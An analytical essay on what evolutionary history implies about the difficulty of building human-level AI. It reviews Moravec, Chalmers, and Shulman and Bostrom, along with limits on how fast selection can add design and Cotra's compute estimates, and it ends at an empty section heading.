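# What Evolutionary Timescales Can and Cannot Tell Us About the Difficulty of General Intelligence

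## The arguments and the history they start from

Evolutionary arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) use the history of life on Earth as evidence of how hard it is to build a machine that thinks as well as a person. Natural selection produced humans without foresight or a goal, so engineers, who have both, can probably produce human-level intelligence too, and probably in far less time than evolution took. Writers on AI have made versions of this argument since the 1970s and have drawn very different forecasts from it.

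In this debate, general intelligence means the ability to learn and solve problems across very many kinds of task, with humans as the usual, if rough, standard. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, count a machine as human-level if it matches or exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest. They doubt that any machine will match people evenly, since software already beats them in many fields. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets the bar at an average human and measures intelligence by behaviour alone. He also takes seriously the objection that no single quantity should be called intelligence, since abilities that occur together in people may occur separately in other systems. This objection matters here because "evolution produced intelligence" covers seeing, moving, planning and talking, which evolved at very different times.

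### Natural selection as a search

Organisms of one species differ, and offspring inherit some of the differences. Variants that leave more offspring become more common, new mutations arise among them, and the cycle repeats. This process can be described as a search in which each genome is a candidate design, mutation and sexual recombination produce new candidates, and survival and reproduction test them. If a change helps only in combination with a later change, selection does not favor it until the later change occurs.

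Turing (1950) proposed building a machine that learns like a child, and compared the process to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. Turing hoped this would be faster than evolution, since an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Evolution depends on the right mutation happening to occur, and the same failed genetic combinations recur because there is no record of them.

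How much work such a search takes depends on whether it can be divided into stages. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) that the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. With n parts and k options for each, there are kⁿ designs. If the designer can perfect m subassemblies one at a time, the count drops to about m × k^(n/m), plus a small overhead for planning how they fit together. With twenty parts and ten options for each, a complete search covers 10²⁰ designs, while four stages of five parts cover 400,000. Life on Earth is built in layers like this, from amino acids through proteins, cells and organs to whole animals.

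But this saving is possible only if someone or something can tell a good subassembly from a bad one before the whole thing exists. In biology, this means that every intermediate form has to be a living creature that does well enough to reproduce. Most of the disagreement over how hard intelligence was to evolve is about whether an unbroken series of such creatures connects a simple nerve net to a human brain, or whether the series has gaps that only luck could cross.

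### From flight to a two-line argument

Moravec's best-known comparison is between AI and flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. People lacked an engine with enough power for its weight, and once they had one, they surpassed the birds within a few decades. In 1976 he thought AI was still at the stage before such an engine, with computers about a million times too weak.

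The comparison with birds is good evidence that something is possible but weak evidence about when it will happen, because birds were just as visible in 1500 as in 1900. The forecast of flight came from the trend in engines, and Moravec's from the trend in electronics.

The arguments also rest on a premise that Moravec (1976) stated outright in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*: if a device is too difficult for our technology to build, we should not expect to find it in nature, and so anything that evolved cannot be impossibly hard to design. As a claim about the technology of the day, this was false when he wrote it, because no laboratory in the 1970s could build a bacterium from scratch. The premise has to mean something weaker, that engineers will eventually be able to build anything that evolved, and the forecast then depends entirely on how long that takes.

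*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, a 1976 note in the Stanford computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, makes a related objection, that some possible designs are ones evolution could not have reached. The note uses this point against Moravec's case for neural networks. In the larger argument, it implies that engineers may have routes to intelligence that were closed to evolution, because each ancestor had to survive and reproduce, though it doesn't guarantee that engineers will find one.

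Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and the second is that if evolution produced it, then we can produce AI before long. He concludes that there will be AI before long unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. "Before long" means within centuries, so this forecast is much looser than Moravec's. An opponent can reply that evolution needed an enormously complicated history that nobody could repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers responds by adding to both premises that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise easier to accept, but someone who suspects extraordinary luck will now reject the first. The rewording makes the argument's structure clearer but doesn't reduce the disagreement about luck.

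### Two versions, premise by premise

Shulman and Bostrom noticed that people were defending two different arguments under one name. They call one of them the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. If it was non-hard for evolution, then human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
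4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably build it before too long.

The conclusion is that they will. Nothing in it depends on engineers copying evolution's methods.

The other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, does depend on that. It keeps premises 1 and 2 and replaces the rest with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to run an artificial evolution with as much total selecting power as natural selection applied in our own past. If so, running it should produce some of the same results, including human-level intelligence.

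Shulman and Bostrom explain "non-hard" by contrasting two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare, there is no smooth path, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. Premise 2 rules out Hard Intelligence, but our existence alone can't establish that premise, because the inhabitants of the one lucky planet would also see that intelligence had evolved there. Support for premise 2 has to come from details of the evolutionary record or from a theory of how observers should reason about their own existence.

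Premise 3 needs evidence from outside biology, because it compares engineers with natural selection and fossils carry no information about engineers. Shulman and Bostrom say explicitly that optimism about human ingenuity needs its own evidence. They add that someone optimistic enough would expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution, which would make premise 2 unnecessary. The evolutionary part of the argument therefore matters only for people who think engineers are good enough to match blind selection on a manageable problem, but not good enough to solve any problem at all. I suspect most participants hold this intermediate view, but they rarely say so.

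Premise 4 is the one Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant. It still assumes funding, interest in the research and no catastrophe, conditions that Chalmers covers with his exception for disasters and bans.

The hardware premise in the evolutionary-algorithms version depends on outside estimates of how much computing power people will have and how much of evolution's effort an engineer could skip. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even another century of hardware growth at the historical pace would not make a straightforward re-run of evolution feasible. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how much effort an engineer could skip, which they had no good way to estimate. They fell back on the argument from problem difficulty, which avoids the calculation because it doesn't quantify "extremely difficult".

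### Possibility, cost and shape

Either version can seem to establish more than it does, because people tend to combine three separate conclusions: that human-level AI is possible, that finding it takes a particular amount of search, and that it will arrive in a particular way, either gradually or suddenly.

Showing that general intelligence can be built requires only one working example, the human brain, and the assumption that the brain is a physical machine. The argument doesn't depend on when the steps in the brain's evolution occurred or how lucky they were. Even if the odds of evolving a human brain were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the brain exists, and a sufficiently good engineer could in principle build something equivalent.

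The dates start to matter when we estimate how much effort evolution needed to produce intelligence, but they aren't enough on their own. Time spent selecting for disease resistance, for example, shouldn't be counted as time spent searching for intelligence. The estimate also depends on how many candidates there were, how much effort it took to test each one, how much of the testing bore on intelligence, and how many other planets had life that never evolved intelligence.

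The question of shape is whether ability rises steadily with effort or whether some small change in size, design or training brings a large gain (a capability jump). Knowing how much effort a search took doesn't answer this, because a long search might consist of thousands of tiny improvements, or of long stagnation and one lucky find. Birds, in Moravec's example, showed that flight was possible, but not how much work it would take to build an aeroplane or whether the first ones would be better or worse than a pigeon.

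### A calendar

The dates in this table matter throughout the report. The percentages compare each date with Earth's whole history and with the time since nervous systems appeared.

| Event | Years ago | Share of Earth's history | Share of time since first nervous systems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earth forms | 4.54 billion | 100% | – |
| Life (latest date for its origin) | about 4.2 billion | 93% | – |
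| First nervous systems | about 585 million | 13% | 100% |
| Human and chimpanzee lines split | about 6 million | 0.13% | 1% |
| First known stone tools | about 3.3 million | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| Genus *Homo* | about 2.8 million | 0.06% | 0.5% |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 | 0.007% | 0.05% |
| Farming | about 12,000 | 0.0003% | 0.002% |
| Modern science | about 400 | 0.000009% | 0.00007% |

The oldest entries are the least certain. The date given for life is that of the last common ancestor of everything now alive, so life must be older. *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* (Westall, 2025) reports that molecular clocks, which estimate dates from accumulated genetic differences, put this ancestor between 4.33 and 4.09 billion years ago.

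Nervous systems rarely fossilize, so their origin has to be dated indirectly. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* explains that jellyfish and their relatives have neurons that almost certainly share an origin with ours, while sponges have none. The last common ancestor of jellyfish and humans therefore probably had neurons. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) dates the group descended from that ancestor to between 587 and 580 million years ago. Comb jellies also have neurons, which may or may not share an origin with ours. If they do, the date moves back by perhaps ten million years, too little to affect the argument here.

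*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages to 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* uses statistical modelling to estimate that the first deliberately flaked stone tools were made about 3.9 million years ago, which would make them older than any found so far. The oldest known tools already predate the oldest known fossils of *Homo*.

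Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, tried to use an earlier calendar of this kind to forecast machine intelligence. He counted 300 million years from the neuron to the worm, about the same from worms to simple vertebrates, and another 300 million from simple vertebrates to humans. Technology had reached electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980, at intervals of thirty years. By analogy, he expected truly smart machines by 2010.

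With the newer dates, the intervals are no longer equal. Carlisle and colleagues' estimates for the common ancestors of two-sided animals and of vertebrates make the three gaps roughly 10, 65 and 505 million years. That leaves no regular pace to extrapolate, and it was never clear why electronics should have followed the same pace. In 2010 itself, Chalmers wrote that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

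### Why the short last stage settles so little

Everything that separates people from chimpanzees arose in the last 0.13% of Earth's history, or the last 1% of the time since nervous systems appeared. How short the last stage looks therefore depends somewhat on the starting point, but it was short by either measure. One might infer that it was also easy, and that ape brains needed only a small change to reach human intelligence. If that is right, AI might also go from ape-level to human-level intelligence suddenly.

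It may be right, but the same dates would appear if intelligence seldom gave animals a net advantage. Large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature, and Shulman and Bostrom note that in a dangerous environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. If so, humans took a long time to evolve because there was little selection for intelligence, and engineers who select only for intelligence could progress much faster at every stage, with no special jump at the end.

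Alternatively, the early stages of evolution may have been slow for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of intelligence. The 1976 comments on Moravec's essay suggest that evolution spent most of its time at the lower levels, perhaps on single cells that had not yet evolved sex. Someone building a computer can plug it into the wall and skip the invention of metabolism, so much of the time evolution took may have no counterpart in engineering.

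The bottom rows of the table raise a different problem, which is that natural selection may not have produced the fastest changes in the record. Fewer than 12,000 years separate farming from science, and Moravec attributed the speed of recent change to culture, the exchange of ideas between people, which works much faster than genes.

Not every row marks a step up in brainpower, either. Making the earliest stone tools required little more than hitting two suitable stones together, and the tools stayed that crude for well over a million years. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* reports that orangutans can make such tools spontaneously when given the right materials, and concludes that the tools probably do not signal a cognitive upgrade. People chose the rows because they found them interesting, and people find recent events in their own ancestry more interesting than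 a hundred million years of worm evolution. Moravec scaled his tree of life by the square root of time, remarking that this "seems to space things nicely". On a linear scale, tool use, which he put at 10 million years ago, and everything after it would have fit in the last 0.25% of his 4-billion-year chart.

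## How fast natural selection can build complexity

The evolutionary record shows roughly how many years each stage took, but estimating how much new design evolved in that time also requires a rate. Since 1957, biologists have proposed several upper limits on how fast selection can change a species, and these differ by factors of thousands. One of them, about one bit of information per generation, became popular in debates about AI because it seems to show that whatever separates humans from apes must be small. Even a correct limit would not show how hard the new design was to find.

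### Haldane's cost of selection

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane started by counting deaths. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, reconstruct the argument. Suppose a fraction p of a population of N individuals carries a better version of some gene (an allele), and everyone else has an extra chance s of dying before reproducing. Then s(1−p)N deaths per generation help the better allele to spread. In the simplest case it spreads at a rate of about s·p(1−p) per generation, so the total number of these "selective deaths", from a starting frequency p₀ until everyone has the allele, is

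N ∫ dp/p = N ln(1/p₀).

The total number of deaths does not depend on the advantage s, because a more strongly favored allele takes over in fewer generations but with more deaths in each. If the allele starts in one of every 10,000 gene copies, the total is about 9N deaths in a species with one copy of each gene, and 18N in a typical case with two. Haldane settled on 30N to allow for cases that require more deaths. He then guessed that these deaths could amount to at most about 10% of the population per generation. At that rate, one substitution (the complete replacement of one allele by another) takes 300 generations.

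The first half of this argument has held up better than the second. Haldane got from deaths to a speed limit by comparing the average individual with an ideal one that carried every favored allele then spreading. When many alleles are spreading at once, no individual carries them all. Warren Ewens redid the calculation using the fittest individual likely to exist in a population of a million. For alleles that each raise fitness by 1%, he got one substitution about every 20 generations.

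Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein built models that don't use the ideal individual. Each adult produces k young, selection can only remove the surplus, and the minimum spacing between substitutions is ln(1/p₀)/ln k. This gives 97 generations when k = 1.1, which corresponds to Haldane's 10%, and 13 when k = 2. The spacing therefore depends mostly on the size of the surplus, and Haldane had very little data on that. Matheson and colleagues estimated it from records of 517 genetic types of the small plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, grown in eight environments. In every environment, the share of deaths that contributed to adaptation was well above 10%. The conditions were not natural, and a plant that sheds thousands of seeds is a poor model for an ape, but the result removes the main reason for treating 300 generations as a general rule.

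### From deaths to bits

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Motoo Kimura proposed measuring adaptation by the genetic information it adds, which a count of substitutions doesn't show. The less likely a genetic outcome is to arise by chance, the more information it contains. If an allele has no advantage and starts at frequency p₀, it takes over with probability p₀. Selection that makes the takeover certain therefore adds log₂(1/p₀) bits, or about 13 bits if the allele starts at a frequency of one in 10,000. Haldane's cost of selection for the same event is ln(1/p₀) per head of population, so the information gained is proportional to the cost. Kimura put the cost at 0.199 per generation, which corresponds to 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that the ancestors of today's higher animals had gained around 10⁸ bits, or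 about 12 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

Robert Worden published a similar limit in 1995, and *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden 2022) restates and defends it. He measures information in the traits of a species, not in its DNA. If half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and later all have blue, the species has gained one bit. When a pair has m offspring and two survive to replace the parents, selection adds at most about log₂(m/2) bits. Four offspring allow one bit per generation and sixteen allow three. This limit applies to the combined total for everything under selection, including the immune system, the limbs and the brain.

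Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the one-bit limit into discussions of AI in 2007 with a blog post, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, which also proposed a limit on how much DNA selection can maintain. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 10⁸ per generation. If removing each harmful mutation requires one death, selection can protect only about 10⁸ bases from decay, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base. Later computer simulations did not support the argument.

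### What sex changes

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in the chapter on sex and evolution in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. Every generation, the population doubles and the less fit half dies. Without sex, new differences come only from mutation, and the population gains up to about one bit per generation.

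In sexual reproduction, each child gets a random mixture of its parents' bits. In a population of random genomes of G bits, the number of good bits varies between individuals like the number of heads in G coin tosses, with a standard deviation of √G/2. A single death can remove thousands of bad bits at once, and removing the worse half of the population raises the average number of good bits by a fixed fraction of the standard deviation. The next round of mixing restores most of the variation, so the gain is on the order of √G bits per generation, or 10,000 for a genome of 100 million bits.

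Worden calls this model absurd. His main objection is that fitness isn't a sum. A protein's usefulness depends on how the whole chain folds, a series of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes, and a complex organ fails if one essential part is wrong. He also argues that sex can't speed up the spread of a better variant. In his example, a fish evolves a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. The organ evolves in ten stages. Each stage adds four bits, raises fitness by 2%, and takes about 130 generations to spread through half the population. The process takes 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

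The example gives this result because the stages happen one after another. If the ten improvements were useful independently, they could all spread at the same time, and recombination (the mixing of parental genes) would bring them together in the same animals, so the total would be much closer to 130 generations than to 1,300. MacKay's model also works much the same way when fitness is a product of many factors rather than a sum, because ranking individuals by the product is the same as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms. The model fails when one change is useless or fatal without another.

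The disagreement is partly about whether evolution was adjusting existing traits or assembling new parts. Living animals already have working organs, and many of the differences between them are matters of degree, such as slightly more of one protein or slightly faster growth of one tissue. Many of these traits depend on large numbers of DNA sites, each with a small effect. MacKay's model is a reasonable approximation of how evolution adjusts such traits, but a poor one of how it assembles a new part.

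Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a ceiling that doesn't depend on choosing between these models of fitness. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes from what they would be without it. If selection determines n DNA bases exactly and leaves the rest to chance, that is 2n bits. A slight shift at each of a thousand sites also counts. The gain per generation can't exceed k·N·C, where N is the population size and k is 1 without sex and 2 if selection acts on the choice of both parents. C measures how unequal reproduction is:

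C = Σ x·w·log₂ w,

summed over genetic types, where x is a type's share of the population and w its fitness relative to the average. If every type has the same expected number of offspring, C is zero.

The factor N makes this ceiling far higher than Kimura's or Worden's. Hledík and colleagues trace the older limits to calculations that left out chance and so in effect assumed strong selection. Suppose one individual in a hundred has a better allele and only carriers reproduce. The allele takes over in one generation. C is log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits, and the population gains the same amount, although the ceiling would allow many times more. Most of that selection only makes the allele spread faster, without adding to the final gain. With weak selection, the gain can approach N bits for each unit of C.

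Weak selection also maintains information efficiently. In one simulation, 40 individuals with 1,000 freely recombining sites maintained 88 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per site, with C averaging 0.0012 per generation. Without recombination, the same C maintains less information. Yudkowsky's rule of one death per mutation is therefore far too strict for a sexual species whose traits depend on many weakly selected sites, but it is more accurate where selection on each site is strong.

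Other papers derive different limits on the speed. *Limits on the Evolutionary Rates of Biological Traits* (García-Pintos, 2022) derives inequalities that link the rate of change to the amount of variation in the population, whether the change comes from selection, mutation or chance. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* (Weissman and Barton, 2012) studies genes that lie close together on a chromosome. Parents usually pass these genes on together, so two good mutations that arise in different individuals compete until recombination joins them. Weissman and Barton estimate that this competition limits adaptation to about one substitution per centimorgan every 200 generations. A centimorgan is a stretch of chromosome short enough that recombination splits it in about 1% of cases. Their model is a best case because it assumes an endless supply of good mutations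 and no bad ones.

### The human line as an example

If humans and chimpanzees split 6.5 million years ago, which is slightly generous, and a generation lasts 25 years, there have been 260,000 generations since the split. The table shows how much change each ceiling would allow in that time. The calculation for Weissman and Barton uses a human genome of about 3,500 centimorgans, and the one for Hledík and colleagues uses the values from their human example (an effective population of 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03).

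| Ceiling | Rate | Total over 260,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 1 substitution per 300 generations | about 870 substitutions |
| Nei and Felsenstein, k = 1.1 | 1 substitution per 97 generations | about 2,700 substitutions |
| Ewens, alleles worth 1% | 1 substitution per 20 generations | about 13,000 substitutions |
| Weissman and Barton | 17.5 substitutions per generation | about 4.5 million substitutions |
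| Kimura | 0.29 bits per generation | 9 kilobytes |
| Worden, four offspring per pair | 1 bit per generation | 32 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues | 600 bits per generation | about 20 megabytes |
| MacKay, 100 million selected bits | about 10,000 bits per generation at first | no effective limit |

Thirty-two kilobytes is about 5,000 words of plain text. By contrast, MacKay's rate over the same period would give 2.6 billion bits, 26 times as many as the genome in his model has under selection. Half of the 100 million bits are already good at the start, and at the initial rate the population would correct the other half in 5,000 generations. The rate falls as variation runs out, but the population would still finish in a small part of the time available, so this ceiling doesn't constrain human evolution.

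These figures are upper limits, not estimates of what happened. With the settings used in the table, Hledík and colleagues find that selection could in theory specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations, but they consider this unlikely to have happened. Some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. The gap between the true figure and the limit depends on how many sites affected each trait, how weakly selection acted on each site, and whether each improvement was useful without the others. Nobody has measured these factors for the whole history of the human brain.

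Worden concludes from his limit that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates, and that the human brain has more circuits but few new kinds. Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, or about 100 million generations. If a tenth of a bit per generation went into the brain, no animal brain can contain much more than 10 million bits of evolved design. The human brain's rapid growth happened in only the last 2 million years, which is 80,000 generations at 25 years each. (Worden gives 10,000, which would make a generation 200 years long.)

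The calculation doesn't establish this, though it may well be true. It compares a maximum for the recent period with a maximum for the whole period, so it gives the real proportion only if evolution ran equally close to the maximum throughout. If brains were under little selection for most of those 500 million years and under intense selection in hominins (the species closer to us than to chimpanzees), the human share would be larger. DNA comparisons between humans and apes are better evidence on this than any calculated maximum.

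### How long the search takes

The speed limits mostly concern how long a beneficial variant takes to spread. The variant also has to appear first, which can take much less time than spreading or vastly more, depending on the adaptation.

Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger's *A Pessimistic Estimate of the Time Required for an Eye to Evolve* (1994) describes the best-known fast case. It lays out a path from a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, between a dark layer and a transparent one, to an eye with a lens like a fish's. Each step changed some length, width or density by 1% and made the image sharper. The 1,829 steps multiply to a total change of about 80 million-fold. Nilsson and Pelger assumed weak selection and little variation, so that the eye changed by only 0.005% per generation. At that rate, the whole path would take about 364,000 generations, which is less than half a million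 years for a small animal that breeds once a year.

This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks that a good eye needs more time to evolve than the Earth has had. But Nilsson and Pelger chose the path themselves, and they could work out from geometry and optics that each step would help. Nobody can lay out a similar path from an ape's brain to a human's, because nobody knows which changes to the brain would count as the 1% steps. Their model also leaves out the nervous system needed to use the image.

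*There's Plenty of Time for Evolution* (2010), by Herbert Wilf and Warren Ewens, explains why such paths are fast. Suppose the target is a word of L letters from an alphabet of K. Guessing the whole word at once takes about K^L attempts, as in Moravec's count of designs. But if each correct letter is useful by itself, selection keeps it while the other positions go on changing. After r rounds, the expected number of wrong letters is L(1−1/K)^r, which falls to about one when r is near K ln L. For 20,000 letters and an alphabet of 40, that is about 400 rounds, while the number of possible words has more than 32,000 digits. A round takes longer than a generation, because a good mutation has to arise and spread, but with any realistic allowance for this, selection is still far faster than guessing.

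The result depends on the assumption that each letter is useful by itself. Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014) and asked how the search time grows with the length of the sequence that has to change. They found that on many fitness landscapes (maps from each possible genome to its fitness) the time grows exponentially, so each added letter multiplies it by a constant factor. This can happen even if fitness rises towards the target across a wide region around it, because far more sequences lie outside that region. But if some process keeps producing new starting points a few changes away from the target, for example by repeatedly copying an existing gene, the time grows only polynomially, as a fixed power of the length, because the search can keep restarting near a solution instead of exploring the rest of the space.

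Evolution can be slow even on a smooth fitness landscape. Artem Kaznatcheev showed in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) that some landscapes with a single peak, and an uphill path to it from everywhere, still take more than polynomial time to climb if mutations arrive and spread one at a time, because the path can be enormously long. On certain rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process can quickly reach even a local peak, given standard assumptions in computer science. But a population that never reaches a peak can keep improving indefinitely, and there is no reason to think that the human brain is a peak. So although evolution can't be relied on to find the best design, these results don't show that it has trouble finding a good one.

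### Small designs can be hard to find

The number of bits in a design is therefore a poor measure of how much searching it took to find. In Worden's fish example, a 40-bit sense organ that is useless until complete would turn up by chance in about one fish in a trillion. If every four bits added are useful, the same organ can evolve in stages, each of which would turn up in one fish in sixteen.

The same distinction applies to Worden's argument against a theory of language by Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues. In their theory, the human brain acquired the operation that combines words into larger units in a single event within the last 200,000 years. Worden assumes that this took 24 bits of new design in a breeding population of about 10,000. He calculates odds of one in 2,048 and treats them as a reason to reject the theory, but these are the odds for a single generation. If each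 generation is an independent trial, the expected wait is 2,048 generations, or about 51,000 years, which fits easily into the time available. With ten more bits, the wait would be about 52 million years, which is far too long.

Blind guessing can also achieve only so much, even on a whole planet. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived on Earth. Even 10⁴⁰ random attempts would only be enough to find a design of about 133 bits, or 17 bytes. Baum concluded that evolution can't have worked by brute force, which must be right for any organism as a whole. Evolution must have found nearly all of an organism's design in pieces that were useful at the time.

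However, even the strictest ceiling in bits is compatible with extraordinary luck, and it can't rule out a hard step (a necessary change whose expected waiting time is longer than a planet stays habitable). Shulman and Bostrom point out that Baum considered only one planet. With 10⁴⁰ creatures on each planet, a single gap of about 3,450 bits with nothing useful in between would make intelligence as rare as in their Hard Intelligence scenario (one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰). That gap is about 430 bytes, or one seventy-fifth of the 32 kilobytes that Worden's limit allows for the human line.

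The size of a design is hard to measure. The usual method is to count the DNA sites where a mutation would do harm. In people this is at least 7% of the genome, or about 49 megabytes. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) uses a standard model of a genome with 5 million sites to show how misleading this count can be. If the sites don't interact, selection changes about three quarters of them and finds the best possible genome. If every site interacts with every other, the population gets stuck after about 17 improvements. Any single mutation would then do harm, so the usual count gives 10 million bits, even though selection has altered only a handful of the sites and the rest are still random.

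Some argue from the one-bit limit that evolution added little to the ape brain, so engineers have little left to find and AI should be easy. The first claim depends on a limit that sexual species can exceed, and the second doesn't follow even if the first is true. A 32-kilobyte program is easy to find if every few correct bytes make it work slightly better. But if it does nothing until a particular 430 bytes are right, random search will never find it, and engineers would have to work out those bytes some other way.

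## Counting the computation evolution used

A limit on how fast selection can work doesn't tell us how much computation evolution used. Forecasters who want to compare evolution with AI training have tried to estimate that amount in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and a computer's speed is the number of these it performs each second (FLOP/s). Two well-known estimates, from 2012 and 2020, count the operations a computer would need to imitate every animal nervous system since the first. Their headline numbers look very different, mostly because one is a speed and the other is a total.

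### The insect estimate

Shulman and Bostrom argue that testing the candidates would take the most computation in an artificial evolution, because a test of intelligence means letting a brain develop, learn and act. So they count neurons and ignore the 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells now alive. They start with 10¹⁹ insects and give each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly. They chose a high figure on purpose, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. This gives 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiply by ten to cover everything else with a brain, from tiny crustaceans to mammals. Humans add very little to the total, since before farming there were fewer than 10 million of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

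The next input is the computation needed to simulate one neuron for one second, which depends on how detailed the simulation must be. Finally, Shulman and Bostrom assume that the computer must simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, so it must run a billion times faster than evolution did. The table shows their inputs.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
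|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Realistic electrical behavior | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Separate parts of each neuron | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

They give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too low. To get 10³¹, simulating each neuron would have to take only a thousandth of a FLOP per second, or one operation every 17 minutes. Perhaps they divided by the same factor of a thousand twice.

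The slip affects their conclusion that another century of hardware growth would not be enough. The fastest computer in their comparison ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and they assumed a tenfold gain every 6.7 years. A century of that growth gives 15 orders of magnitude, which just about reaches 10³¹. So the corrected range supports their conclusion, but the printed range doesn't, at least at its low end.

### The worm estimate

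In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI model with the methods of 2020. A transformative model is one with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She gave six estimates and weighted them by plausibility. The largest estimate, the evolution anchor, is the amount of computation that all animal nervous systems have performed since neurons appeared.

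Cotra puts the first neurons about 600 million years ago and rounds this to 10¹⁶ seconds, although it is closer to 2 × 10¹⁶. For the animals alive at any moment, she uses nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms with a population of somewhere between 10²⁰ and 10²². The laboratory worm *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), and she allows each worm 10,000 FLOP/s. The calculation is

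10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s per worm = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

By the same accounting, the 7 billion people alive when she wrote performed about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, nearly as much as the worms. But the human population has been in the billions for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Ten million people would perform 10²² FLOP/s, or about 10³⁵ FLOP over 300,000 years, which is a millionth of Cotra's total. Almost all of the computation in the evolution anchor predates humans.

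### Comparing a speed with a total

Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP is slightly below the whole of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, although it seems to be near the high end when set directly against their 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. Their numbers are speeds, and they depend on the arbitrary choice of a one-year run. A ten-year run would need a tenth of the speed and the same number of operations. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the corrected low end of their range is a total of 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, or three times Cotra's figure.

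The estimates agree at the low end partly by luck. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms have about 3 × 10²³ neurons in total, each performing around 33 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom count about thirty times as many neurons but, at the level of detail that needs the least computation, assume about a thirtieth as many FLOP/s for each. With Cotra's figure per neuron, their total would be about thirty times her total for worms.

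Neither paper treats its figure as the most likely cost of AI. Cotra's six anchors, with the typical (median) requirement under each and the probability she gave it, were:

| Anchor | What it starts from | Median (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized model that learns from tasks of seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
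| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | A brain-sized model that learns from tasks of hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | A brain-sized model that learns from tasks of months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough. She thought someone could defend 25% for this, but she couldn't see how anyone would defend 50% or more. She also spread the evolution anchor over a very wide range, mostly downward, because she expected engineers to find ways to use less computation. She left its center at 10⁴¹ partly because she might have undercounted. For early animals with only a few neurons, for example, simulating their DNA could take more computation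 than simulating their nerves.

### Which animals count

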